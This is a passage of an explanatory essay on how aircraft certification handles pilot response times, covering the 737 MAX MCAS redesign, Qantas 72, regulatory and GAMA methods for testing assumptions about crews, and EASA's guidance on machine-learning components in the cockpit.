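| A quarter of that speed | 40 seconds | 0.045% | About 4.5 |
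| Full speed, stops after 2 degrees, repeats after a 5-second pause | 15 seconds | 2.8% | About 280 |
| Full speed, stops after 2 degrees, never repeats | Unlimited | None | None from this fault |

Slowing the movement helps a great deal, but to meet the target the designer would have to give pilots about 53 seconds to respond. Pilots may also take longer to notice a slower movement. In the FAA's autopilot experiments, the median response time was about 3 seconds for a violent roll and 15 seconds for a gentle drift of the nose. If halving the speed also doubled the median response time to 8 seconds, the share of pilots who respond too late would stay at 9 percent.

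The result also depends on how long the slowest pilot in 10,000 takes, which nobody has measured. With a geometric standard deviation of 3 instead of 2, the design that allows 53 seconds would miss the target by a factor of almost 100. The wider spread is quite plausible, because one of about two dozen pilots in the FAA study took 43 seconds to disconnect the autopilot during the violent roll. With a median of three seconds and a geometric standard deviation of 2, only about one pilot in 16,000 would take that long.

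A firm limit on the total movement avoids this problem because the pilot no longer has a deadline. To set the limit, engineers can calculate and test how far the stabilizer can move before the pilot can't hold the nose up. But the limit has to cover repeated movements too. In the example, a two-degree limit on each command gives the pilot only five more seconds if the function can start again.

### How Boeing limited MCAS

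Boeing kept MCAS after the accidents. In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2020) explained that without MCAS, the control column would feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall. MCAS still moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, and by up to 2.5 degrees per command. Boeing changed what can trigger a command, how often this can happen and how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total.

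The first change prevents a false reading from one sensor from triggering MCAS. Each flight control computer now receives the angle of attack from both sides of the aircraft. If the two values differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time once the flaps are up, the computer switches off MCAS and the older speed trim function for the rest of the flight. A caution light comes on, but the pilots don't need to do anything. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the two Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, so this check would have disabled MCAS on all three.

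Boeing could not set the threshold much closer to zero, because healthy sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage differ slightly, especially during manoeuvres. For differences of up to 5.5 degrees, the computer therefore uses the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. If the previous result was 3 degrees and the sensors now read 3 and 7, it uses 3. This reduces the effect of a fluctuating sensor reading.

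MCAS can still run on one sensor if the aircraft directly detects a failure in the other sensor's electrical circuit. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and would cause at most one limited command.

Boeing also removed the reset that had allowed MCAS to start again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. MCAS can now activate only when the measured angle rises past the threshold while the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. It cannot activate again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold. If a pilot trims during a command, MCAS pauses and may then complete only the unused part of that command. A sensor stuck at a high value can therefore cause one command at most. If the sensor was already stuck when the flaps came up, as on Ethiopian 302, it should cause none.

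A sensor that swung between high and low values might still activate MCAS several times, so Boeing limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total. The computer compares the stabilizer's position with its position when MCAS first activated, and switches MCAS off while the pilots can still keep the aircraft level with the column, without using the trim or cutout switches. Boeing's *737 Updates* states that MCAS will never command more than a pilot can counteract with the column alone. The FAA does not expect MCAS ever to reach this limit, given the other changes.

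Pulling the column still does not stop MCAS, but it is now enough to overcome whatever MCAS has done. Boeing had assumed this was already true before the accidents.

While reviewing the new software, engineers found that a fault in the processor or memory of a flight control computer could also make the stabilizer run away nose-down, even with both sensors working. The FAA considered such a fault extremely remote, but the aircraft's safety would have depended on the pilots responding promptly. Boeing therefore made the two computers check each other's trim commands. If a command differs from the expected one for a total of one second, the healthy computer takes over and blocks the faulty one. At the rate MCAS moves the stabilizer, it would travel about a quarter of a degree in that time.

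The FAA applied the same standard to all these faults. After any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must be "not dependent on the timeliness of the flightcrew" in carrying out an emergency procedure. For this one system, the agency no longer considered whether pilots could respond within a few seconds and instead required a design that would keep the aircraft safe if they took longer.

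### What the Technical Advisory Board examined

The FAA asked specialists who had played no part in the original certification to challenge the redesign. They came from the FAA, NASA and the Volpe transportation research centre. Their report, the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), covers the safety analysis, software, cockpit, procedures and training.

The board learned that Boeing had considered repeated MCAS activations during development and judged them no more hazardous than a single activation. Boeing had assumed that the pilot would fully cancel each command with the electric trim. When the board's pilots tried this in Boeing's engineering simulator, they needed considerable attention and constant trimming to control the aircraft. This is fairly direct evidence against Boeing's assessment, especially since these pilots knew what was happening.

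The board also tested the new software near its limits. Its pilots flew with the sensors disagreeing by 5.4 degrees, just below the difference that switches MCAS off, and tested manoeuvres for escaping wind shear and avoiding the ground. The board asked Boeing for more analysis of combined faults in the trim system and the spoilers, the panels that reduce lift on the wings. It concluded that the redesign was safe and complied with the rules.

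The simulator did not move, and its manual trim wheel did not take realistic force to turn. Boeing's data showed that turning the wheel could take more than 50 pounds of force within the aircraft's normal and operational range. FAA rules set no maximum force and have only a general ban on requiring exceptional strength. The board later accepted a Boeing report on the forces but had not tested them itself. The new limits on MCAS make the high forces less worrying, because pilots should no longer have to turn the wheel urgently after a false activation.

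The redesign left the cutout switches unchanged. On the previous 737, a pilot could switch off the automatic trim and still use the electric trim switches on the control wheel. On the MAX, the cutout switches remove all power from the trim motor. The board thought that separate switches would serve no purpose under the current checklists, and that pilots who improvised with them could make the situation worse. That is reasonable for the redesigned aircraft. On the original MAX, separate switches might have let the Ethiopian crew stop MCAS and keep the quickest way to bring the nose back up.

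Even a careful check can miss a hazard, because software can meet its requirements and still be dangerous, as the original MCAS was. Early in the review, in May 2019, the board found no problems with how the companies had developed the software, but it assumed that Boeing's requirements for it were complete. A more detailed safety analysis then led Boeing to change those requirements and add cross-checks between the computers.

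### How much time do other industries allow?

Nuclear power stations are the usual example of designs that give people more time to respond. In many countries, designers work to a rule that operators should not have to do anything for roughly the first 30 minutes after a fault, which gives them time to find out what has happened. WENRA, an association of European nuclear regulators, expects safety systems to start automatically or work passively during that time, and expects designers to justify any exception.

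An override that always works lets people defeat a correct automatic action as well as a wrong one. At Three Mile Island, emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but operators who had misread the state of the reactor cut back the flow within about five minutes.

Cars with automated lane keeping allow much less time. These systems steer, accelerate and brake on motorways, and the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes the system, not the driver, as being in primary control while it is active. *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, says the rules first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h and now allow up to 130 km/h.

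When such a system reaches the limit of what it can handle, it signals the driver to take over. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* normally requires it to keep driving for at least ten seconds after the signal, which is about 360 metres at 130 km/h. If the driver still has not responded, the car slows down and stops by itself. After a severe failure, however, the car may begin to stop at once.

With the response times assumed in the earlier illustration, about 9 percent of drivers would miss the ten-second deadline. The regulation allows this because the car then stops itself, which is risky on a motorway but much less so than driving on with nobody in control. Aircraft certification has no such fallback after its four seconds. If the pilot has not responded by then, the fault continues unless the designer has limited it.

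An airliner cannot stop in the air or shut down like a reactor, so neither rule would transfer directly. A designer could still require the aircraft to stay controllable for a long time after a fault, even if the crew does not act promptly. The redesigned MCAS roughly meets that standard, and the damaged A380 of Qantas flight 32 stayed controllable while its crew worked through messages for 50 minutes.

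### Qantas 72: a limited system that still injured people

A limit that keeps the aircraft recoverable may not protect the people inside it. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending short bursts of false values. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the pilots received a stream of cautions, along with false stall and overspeed warnings, but nothing that suggested a problem with the flight controls.

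Two minutes later the nose dropped abruptly. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft then responded normally, and he recovered it after it had lost 690 feet. By then people without seat belts had hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The flight control computers had lowered the nose because they had calculated from false data that the angle of attack was dangerously high. Two protective functions together commanded ten degrees of movement from the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the aircraft. This was the most they could command in those conditions, with one function limited to four degrees and the other to six.

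The A330 already compared three sensors, unlike the original MCAS. The computers normally used the average of the first two and checked both against the third. If either of the first two suddenly deviated, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next readings without checking them properly. A single false spike did no harm, but a second one present when the 1.2 seconds ended entered the calculation. Most of the spikes on the flight did not coincide with that moment.

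The other limits worked. A second pitch-down less than three minutes later was milder, because the computers had detected inconsistencies in their own commands and shut down one of the two functions. Close to the ground, neither function could have responded to such spikes. Below 500 feet, one needed the high reading to last two seconds, by which time the computers would have rejected the sensor. The other operated only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear retracted. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude even if the pilots did nothing.

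The ATSB therefore thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft, and classed its effect as hazardous but not catastrophic. This was the only such event in 28 million flight hours, within the limit of one per 10 million hours for hazardous failures. But a single event is weak evidence of a rate, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as one per 5 million hours. Airbus redesigned the calculation so that false data from one unit could no longer cause a pitch-down.

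Better diagnosis would hardly have helped, because the captain responded correctly at once and the command ended before he could have done anything else. When the crew landed 50 minutes later, the warnings were continuing and they still didn't know the cause. They had called the airline's maintenance staff by satellite phone. The staff noticed that many of the messages involved the faulty unit, but at first had no action to recommend. The limits let the crew fly and land the aircraft without knowing what was wrong with it, but did not prevent the injuries.

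### What do limits cost?

A system that switches itself off can no longer do its job. When the redesigned MCAS shuts down, the pilots also lose speed trim. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* describes both functions as good to have but unnecessary for flying the aircraft. The FAA's flight tests confirmed that the aircraft could continue and land safely after both failed completely. Its stall behaviour also met the rules with or without them. Losing MCAS does little harm because it matters only in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly.

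Extra checks add complexity and can go wrong too. Leeham News points out how little of MCAS had to change to make a false activation harmless. That is fair for the basic logic, but the cross-checks between computers were harder to get right. During Boeing's test flights, a warning light came on because the two computers were working from slightly different data. Boeing revised the software to bring their calculations closer. One computer then relied on a signal from the other, so Boeing added another monitor to check that signal. At power-up and after every landing, the aircraft also has to test the switches that block a faulty computer, to catch hidden faults.

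Airbus introduced the flaw behind Qantas 72 when it revised a calculation to fix a problem found in test flights before certification. The revised version mishandled the end of the 1.2 seconds. The safety assessment had identified the danger that false data could push the nose down, but not the pattern of spikes that would cause it.

Some functions need so much authority that a tight limit would defeat their purpose. A stall protection that could barely move the elevators might not prevent a stall, although it would do no harm if it activated wrongly. Limiting a function's authority can keep it both safe and useful only if the largest movement it needs is smaller than the largest wrong movement that people can withstand. MCAS meets this condition because a pilot can hold the nose up against a full command. The A330's protections did not meet it at cruising speed, at least for passengers without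 seat belts.

Switching off is also a poor response during an automatic landing in fog, when the pilots may see the runway only seconds before touchdown. The FAA therefore allowed exceptions for the redesigned 737 MAX. When two autopilot channels fly the landing together, the computers do not cross-check each other's trim commands in this way, and a new feature that disconnects the autopilot shortly after a stall warning does not apply. Some of these aircraft have a fail-operational landing system, which can complete the landing after one failure. The designers of such a system cannot rely on a small limit or a quick shutdown, so they need enough independent channels to keep flying and a reliable way to tell which channel is faulty.

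## How do regulators and manufacturers now test assumptions about pilots?

The FAA's strict standard for the redesigned 737 MAX covered only one system on that aircraft. Designers still count on pilots to respond promptly to many other faults, so someone has to check whether pilots will do what a safety assessment assumes.

### What the NTSB asked for

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Two concerned tools to help pilots diagnose failures. The other five concerned the assumptions themselves:

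- A-19-10: make Boeing re-examine any 737 MAX assessment that assumed immediate, correct action by pilots against an uncommanded flight control movement. Boeing was to consider every alert that might appear at the same time, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
- A-19-11: make manufacturers do the same for all other US-certified airliners.
- A-19-12: tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 and encourage them to consider it.
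- A-19-13: develop robust methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures.
- A-19-14: write those methods into regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance allows.

The NTSB complained that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond promptly and correctly, but didn't clearly explain how to allow for several alerts at once. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in 2009, had made a similar point to Congress. He thought other crews would probably have done much the same as the two that crashed, and said that "the startle factor is real, and huge" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

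The redesign of the 737 MAX's stabilizer system went further than the NTSB recommended in A-19-10. A-19-11 would take much more work, because it covers thousands of aircraft already in service. The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety assessments does not accomplish this, because it applies to manufacturers seeking approval for a design and does not require them to reopen old assessments. The FAA says the rule addresses some NTSB recommendations, but none of those is from 2019. But the agency can also respond to a recommendation through guidance, and the circular it issued with the rule carries out part of A-19-14.

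### What Congress required

Congress turned several of these ideas into law in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which also set the deadline for modern alerting systems. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors* (2023) reproduces the Act's passages on pilots.

Section 115 requires the FAA to write rules for new versions of existing aircraft. The rules must require manufacturers to assess how each significant design change could affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers must also update the assessment after further significant changes and give FAA staff the data and assumptions behind it. Boeing's extension of MCAS to low speeds in 2016 is the kind of change these rules should cover.

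Section 119 would stop the FAA from certifying an airliner with 30 or more seats unless the manufacturer had designed its systems using realistic pilot response times. The manufacturer would have to support those times with tests, analysis or another technical method, and they would have to reflect what human-factors experts generally accept. Experts may well agree that response times vary with the fault and the pilot, but that would not give a designer a specific time to use.

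This ban takes effect the day after the FAA issues rules based on an expert review. The Act gave the FAA 30 days to begin the review, which covers the assumptions that it and manufacturers rely on. The reviewers were to look at response times when several alerts conflict, differences in pilot competence and training around the world, and how new technology interacts with unchanged systems. The FAA must then issue whatever rules its Administrator considers necessary to carry out their recommendations. Section 119 sets no deadline for finishing the review, and if the Administrator decided that no new rules were necessary, the ban would never begin.

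Section 128 gave the FAA a year to change its policies so that manufacturers include airline pilots in the operational evaluation of a new aircraft. The pilots must have varying levels of experience and come from airlines that expect to fly the aircraft, including foreign ones. This addresses the difference between test pilots and line pilots, but the section doesn't specify how many pilots should take part or which failures they should face.

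### How much did the FAA's guidance change?

The FAA's 2024 circular replaced one from 1988. The agency says the new edition gives fuller guidance on methods and implements section 115 by emphasising clear documentation of failures and of how long pilots take to respond to them.

The way it uses probabilities has not changed since the 1970s, and the numbers are even older. In the 1960s, when British regulators were setting standards for Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to aircraft systems, so they set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all system-related accidents. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic system failures and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each one per billion flight hours. Those 100 do not include failures that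 the manufacturer rates as major because it expects pilots to deal with them, even if such a failure would destroy the aircraft when pilots don't.

When an applicant relies on pilots to reduce the effect of a failure, the FAA asks it to consider what happens if the pilots respond, respond late, or do nothing. If a late response or none would have a severe effect, the applicant may have to treat the failure as an unsafe condition, which would require alerts and an evaluation of how crews respond. The FAA also tells applicants to consider their assumptions about whether pilots can "detect, diagnose, and respond" to a failure, so the assessment now covers diagnosis, although the guidance still allots no separate time for it.

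Applying this guidance honestly to the original MCAS would probably have exposed the problem. Boeing would have had to consider the slow response from its 2012 simulator session as well as the prompt one. It would also have had to assess how the number of simultaneous failures might affect the crew, and whether minor or major failures could be hazardous in combination.

The FAA still lets the analyst assume that pilots will succeed if they can recognise the indications and are not overloaded. People have to judge whether both conditions are met. Boeing's engineers, for example, had concluded that pilots would recognise a turning trim wheel. The FAA says that complex cases may need simulator or flight tests, but it doesn't say how many pilots a test needs, who they should be or how many must succeed. The circular is also voluntary, so an applicant may propose another way to comply.

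### Europe's proposal and the test of realistic scenarios

European regulators have gone further in questioning assumptions about how pilots diagnose failures. EASA observed that crews may not recognise, interpret and respond to a failure as manufacturers had assumed, according to an article reposted by the International Federation of Airworthiness. In 2022, EASA proposed a certification memorandum, CM-SA-002, on checking these assumptions in functional hazard assessments.

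The International Federation of Airworthiness' *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* contains EASA's summary. EASA wanted to fill gaps in existing guidance, including the mental steps pilots take to recognise a failure and work out what is happening. GAMA says the proposed method starts by breaking the crew's response into tasks. The less confident the manufacturer can be that pilots will perform as assumed, the more closely it has to examine the assumption. Assuming that a pilot will level the wings after a roll might need little new evidence, but assuming that one will identify an unfamiliar trim fault among several alerts would need a lot.

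EASA has also revised its guidance on rule 25.1302, which covers equipment pilots use in the cockpit. The rule requires designs to help crews manage the errors a manufacturer can reasonably expect in service. Regulators in different countries had been interpreting it differently, even though their texts matched (CATA, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew*, 2018). CATA, a group of authorities that certify large aircraft, took up the issue in April 2018, six months before the first MAX accident.

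The revised guidance describes tests in which crews fly realistic scenarios while observers look for problems caused by the design. New, complex or highly integrated features need closer scrutiny than familiar ones. After consulting on the text, EASA added that these tests may lead to changes in training and procedures as well as in the design. That is realistic, but it could let a manufacturer respond to a poor result by giving pilots more training or procedures instead of changing the design.

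Standards bodies are working on the same problem. EUROCAE writes European standards for aviation equipment, and its *WG-63 SG-2* lists a draft report on human considerations in functional hazard assessments, with a target publication date of 30 June 2026.

### Who should write the methods?

The NTSB had asked the FAA to develop the methods with help from industry and human-factors experts. GAMA disagreed in 2023 and proposed that industry develop them instead. It relied on an FAA order under which the agency approves an applicant's data, not the analysis technique, and so keeps no list of acceptable techniques. Even a well-established technique does not guarantee a valid result, so the applicant has to show that its data are sound.

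This argument has some merit, because if the FAA endorsed one method, manufacturers might treat passing it as proof that the assumption was right. But manufacturers have a commercial interest in methods that their designs will pass. Ratan Khatwa, a Boeing specialist, chairs the GAMA group that writes these methods, and its other members come from manufacturers, equipment suppliers and GAMA itself. GAMA submits its reports to regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil. Those regulators can reject an applicant's evidence, but GAMA describes its later guides as resources, not requirements.

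GAMA's central proposal in 2023 was that safety engineers should tell human-factors specialists which assessments depend on assumptions about pilots. The specialists would then test the most important of those assumptions and report back. The two teams often work separately, and GAMA thinks sharing this information would help them choose what to test, since testing every failure of every system is unrealistic. GAMA also wants airlines to monitor aircraft in service for early signs that an assumption is wrong. For the 737 radio altimeter, such a check could have started with the 148 false heights that Turkish Airlines had recorded but not used.

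The group accepted that manufacturers might keep using standard response times, but wanted them to validate those times for each particular failure. It wanted the tests to use representative pilots in realistic conditions and to allow for surprise.

### Taking one fault through an error analysis

GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) sets out a method for predicting crew errors. It requires a team with expertise in human factors, flying, system design and safety. The team first lists the tasks pilots perform with the equipment, then checks each task against a list of ways it could go wrong. One such list has 11 entries, including failing to do the task, doing it too early or too late, doing the wrong task and misreading information.

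For each plausible error, the team works out what would happen if nothing prevented or corrected it, and rates the outcome using the same severity classes as for equipment failures. It then adds the safeguards and rates the outcome again. A safeguard can lower the severity by stopping the error from affecting the aircraft, helping pilots notice and correct it, or helping them manage its effects. A guard over a switch only makes the error less likely, so it does not change the severity.

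In this hypothetical example, which is not from GAMA, a false sensor reading makes an airliner's trim function repeatedly push the nose down. The pilots should trim back to neutral and then switch off the trim motor. The table shows the analysis of two possible errors.

| | Crew starts the airspeed checklist instead | Crew switches off the motor before trimming back |
|---|---|---|
| Type of error | Wrong task | Task done too early |
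| Result without safeguards | The trim keeps moving until the pilots cannot hold the nose up | The trim stops far from neutral, and the manual wheel is too heavy to turn |
| Severity without safeguards | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Possible safeguard | An alert telling the crew to deal with the trim first | A switch that stops the automatic trim but leaves the pilots' electric trim working |
| How it helps | The pilots can notice and correct the error | The pilots can still trim back to neutral afterwards |
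| Severity with the safeguard | Major, if they respond to the alert in time | Major |

Both errors end with the same rating, but they need different evidence. The alert works only if pilots who are already dealing with several warnings notice one more and change what they are doing. The analysis has therefore replaced one assumption about how pilots respond with another, which needs its own test. The separate switch also depends on pilots acting, but only as they naturally would when the nose is heavy. Engineers don't need to study pilots to confirm that the trim still works.

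GAMA accepts errors in normal operation if their severity is major or less. It sets no such limit for an error made while responding to a failure, as in this example, because the failure already has its own severity. Instead, the applicant has to show that the design gives pilots the information they need in time and minimises errors that could create further hazards. The method therefore has no clear pass criterion for the errors that mattered most in the MAX accidents.

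If an error in normal operation would still be hazardous or catastrophic even with every practicable safeguard in place, the applicant may argue that it cannot reasonably be expected in service. GAMA lists conditions that make errors more likely, including hidden functions, tasks that pilots seldom practise, time pressure, interruptions and memory items. Nearly all of these conditions were present on the MAX flights. GAMA also warns that a lack of reports does not show that an error is implausible, since it may have happened but not been properly recorded.

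The method has two other gaps. GAMA recommends assessing one error at a time, but accidents often involve several. The Ethiopian crew trimmed back only partly, then cut the power to the motor and later seem to have restored it. The rule behind the analysis also excludes skill errors in manual flying, so it might not cover the nose-up input on Air France 447. In both accidents, the crew's trouble understanding the situation affected how they flew, and an analysis that treats understanding and flying separately may miss this.

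### Which pilots should take part?

An error analysis depends on how well the people doing it can imagine possible errors, so GAMA expects some manufacturers to follow it with simulator or flight tests. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) ranks pilots who fly for airlines or other operators as the first choice for certification tests and test pilots who develop new aircraft as the last. It says anyone who helped design the feature or write the scenarios should not be a participant.

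The sample should include captains and first officers, some with close to the minimum hours needed to fly the aircraft and others with more than 3,000. If possible, it should also include people from two or three cultural or language backgrounds. Where a test needs a complete crew, GAMA recommends taking both pilots from the same operator so that differences between airlines' procedures do not affect the result.

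GAMA wants test participants to receive enough training that nobody can blame their errors on a lack of it. It warns against overemphasising a particular alert, because crews might expect that failure. But a pilot who has just practised with a new system is better prepared than a line pilot who learned about it two years ago. Testing recently trained pilots can separate design problems from training problems, but it probably underestimates how often ordinary crews will have difficulty.

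The recommended number of crews is three to five, including any from the certification authority, in line with European guidance. If one crew in ten would mishandle a fault, a test with three crews would have a 73 percent chance of missing the problem, and a test with five would have a 59 percent chance. Even if all five crews succeeded, the result would be statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 percent.

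GAMA answers that these tests are meant to find out how an error arises and what follows from it, not to measure how often pilots make errors. Five crews serve that purpose quite well when the problem is common. If half of all crews would struggle, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the five would. A small test might well have exposed the problem with MCAS if it had reproduced the false sensor reading and all the alerts.

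### Too weak or too expensive?

The new methods arguably leave too much to judgement. A manufacturer chooses which assumptions to test, designs the scenarios and recruits the pilots. Regulators have to agree, but neither the FAA's circular nor GAMA's guides specify what success rate counts as a pass. If one crew in five fails, the manufacturer can change the design, add training, or argue that nobody could reasonably have expected the crew's error.

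Manufacturers worry about the cost of testing with pilots. GAMA says that a representative group of pilots can be expensive and hard to assemble, especially from several countries, and that confidentiality limits whom a company can invite. Repeated emergencies can tire line pilots, weaken their confidence or teach them responses that would be wrong on the aircraft they normally fly. Different national rules would add to the cost. When the FAA proposed its 2024 rule, almost every organisation that commented wanted it to match the European rule more closely, so that manufacturers would not have to show compliance twice.

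These costs matter less if companies test early. GAMA itself recommends involving representative pilots during development, when a simulator does not have to match the finished aircraft and changes are cheaper. If Boeing had discovered in 2012 that crews could not handle repeated false trim commands, it could have added a second sensor for far less than it cost after the MAX was grounded.

GAMA shares the FAA's doubts about estimating the probability of crew errors, and says that applicants who want to do this should first show that the approach is valid. But even without a precise estimate, applicants can learn something useful by checking whether their conclusion would change if pilots did worse than expected.

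The FAA already recommends that applicants who cannot validate a critical assumption in a safety analysis build in extra conservatism or show that the uncertainty does not affect the conclusion. For the hypothetical airliner with a single trim sensor, no practical number of simulator sessions could show that crews fail rarely enough, so an applicant who followed that advice would have to add a second sensor or limit how far the trim can move. The applicant can avoid the question of how often crews fail because it is allowed to assume that they will carry out a recognisable, manageable response.

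## Does machine learning in the cockpit change the problem?

MCAS was conventional software, and on both accident flights it followed the rules engineers had written. The crashes are therefore evidence about what designers assumed of pilots, but not evidence for or against machine learning, in which engineers train a component on examples instead of writing its rules.

A learned component still needs a severity rating, which may depend on how pilots respond when the component is wrong. Pilots could find it harder to respond than with conventional software, because a learned component can be wrong when nothing has failed.

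### How a learned component goes wrong

Suppose an airliner uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway and guide the aircraft towards it. One evening after rain, low sun makes a parallel taxiway shine, and the network identifies it as the runway. The camera and computer are working, and the network's confidence score is high. The pilots get no alert, and they have no checklist for this because nobody knew it could happen.

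The example is invented, but EASA used a camera-based landing aid as a test case in its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024). The agency expects such systems to fail in unforeseen ways. It warns that pilots may not be trained to recognise these failures and "may not be able to troubleshoot" them.

Conventional software can surprise its designers too. When Airbus assessed the A330's safety, it missed the pattern of false data that led to injuries on Qantas 72. But investigators could write out the A330's logic step by step, and Airbus could correct the faulty step. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of learned values, and retraining it to reject wet taxiways may change how it treats something else. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds that engineers may be unable to fully describe such behaviour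 in the requirements they normally use to specify and check software.

### Putting a number on the errors

A conventional safety assessment gives failure rates for hardware but not for software, which engineers control through a disciplined development process. For a learned component, EASA wants a conservative estimate of how often each kind of error will occur, wherever the assessment requires numbers. One approach it suggests starts from the error rate on the examples used in development, E_in. Engineers then work out a limit on how much worse the component could do on new examples, called the generalisation gap. The error rate in service, E_out, should then satisfy

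E_out ≤ E_in + generalisation gap.

If the landing aid picked the wrong surface on one approach in 100,000 during development and the gap was nine in 100,000, the limit would be one in 10,000. EASA points out that these rates are averages. If wet tarmac and low sun coincide on one approach in 1,000, and all the errors happen then, the aid is wrong on one in ten of those approaches. A pilot who has seen it work hundreds of times has little reason to expect that. EASA therefore suggests looking for conditions in which errors cluster and restricting the aid's use there, but engineers can do this only if their test data include those conditions.

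Adding a second network may not help much. Two networks trained on similar pictures could both choose the taxiway, much as two air data probes can ice over in the same cloud. EASA asks applicants who rely on duplicate networks to check that the networks' errors are uncorrelated. It also acknowledges that linking machine learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

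### What do regulators ask for?

European rules are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

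The concept paper sorts systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, a system helps the pilot perceive or decide. At Level 2, it can decide and act, but the pilot must be able to intervene in every decision or action. At Level 3, a person intervenes only when an alert makes it necessary, or nobody supervises at all. EASA (2026) extended the guidance to Level 3 in a draft third issue released in June. Such systems are probably years away in airliners. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

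At Levels 1 and 2, the pilot is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. The table applies some of the concept paper's provisions to the taxiway example.

| What EASA asks for or suggests | What the pilot still has to do | Would it stop the approach to the taxiway? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that let the pilot judge whether an output is appropriate | Read the explanation and see what is wrong | Perhaps, if it shows which surface the system chose |
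| A measure of confidence, with procedures for when it is low | Follow the procedure | No, because confidence is high |
| A monitor that detects conditions outside those the system was designed for | Respond to the alert | Only if the monitor treats this light as unfamiliar |
| The ability to override every action at Level 2 | Notice the error and take over | Yes, if the pilot notices in time |
| A monitor that shuts the system off and brings in a conventional backup | Nothing at first | Yes, if the monitor has another way to check the position |

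Only the last of these works without the pilot's help. EASA offers it as one way to deal with the risk that remains when engineers cannot fully explain or verify a learned component. Like the bounded authority of the redesigned MCAS, it limits the harm from an error, whatever the cause.

The explanations are meant to improve observability. EASA says they could include the system's goal and the sources of its data, two things the Lion Air crew could not see. The timing depends on the situation. If a system is about to lower the landing gear, for example, it should tell the crew first, partly to avoid startling them. But EASA sees "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation. That is sensible, since nobody can absorb much text in four seconds, but pilots will have to accept or override the fastest actions without being told the reason.

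EASA also wants the system to diagnose its own failures, propose a remedy and carry it out once the pilot agrees. For a failed sensor, this could spare the crew much of the search that delayed the 737 MAX pilots. Self-diagnosis does not help in the taxiway case, because there is no failure for the network to report.

EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that, in its view, placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking applicants whether the pilot's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to establish something similar after the MAX accidents.

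### A limit that depends on the pilot

EASA's firmest protection is a limit on what learned components may do. Designers assign each part of a system an assurance level, with level A requiring the most demanding development process. EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B, which designers normally use where an error could be catastrophic or hazardous. According to Halldale, EASA also bans learning in service, so the system pilots use should behave like the one engineers tested.

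The first limit is weaker than it looks, because the severity class can depend on how pilots are assumed to respond, as it did for MCAS. A company that made Boeing's assumption about a learned trim function could arrive at level C, which EASA would consider. The limit would then allow the kind of system it is meant to exclude. To prevent this, regulators would have to base the limit on how severe the failure would be if the pilots did nothing.

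The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. It opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in such work. That restriction would keep responsibility clear and prevent a learned system from pushing the nose down by itself. But it would also make the pilot the last check on all the system's advice, including advice that is convincing but wrong.

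The FAA's plans are less detailed. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the agency proposes to work within existing safety requirements and introduce AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards, and wants everyone to treat AI as a tool for which people are responsible. These principles are reasonable, but they do not include a way for designers to find out whether pilots would notice a wrong output.

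### Do pilots catch wrong advice?

Developers often answer worries about AI by keeping the pilot in charge. AVweb describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial that organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty. "The pilot remains the decision-maker," says the company, which intends crews to be able to trace how the software reached its advice. How well this protects passengers depends on how often pilots reject bad advice.

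In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, pilots did worse with inaccurate advice than with no advice. The displays did not use machine learning, but a pilot under time pressure would have much the same difficulty with displays that did.

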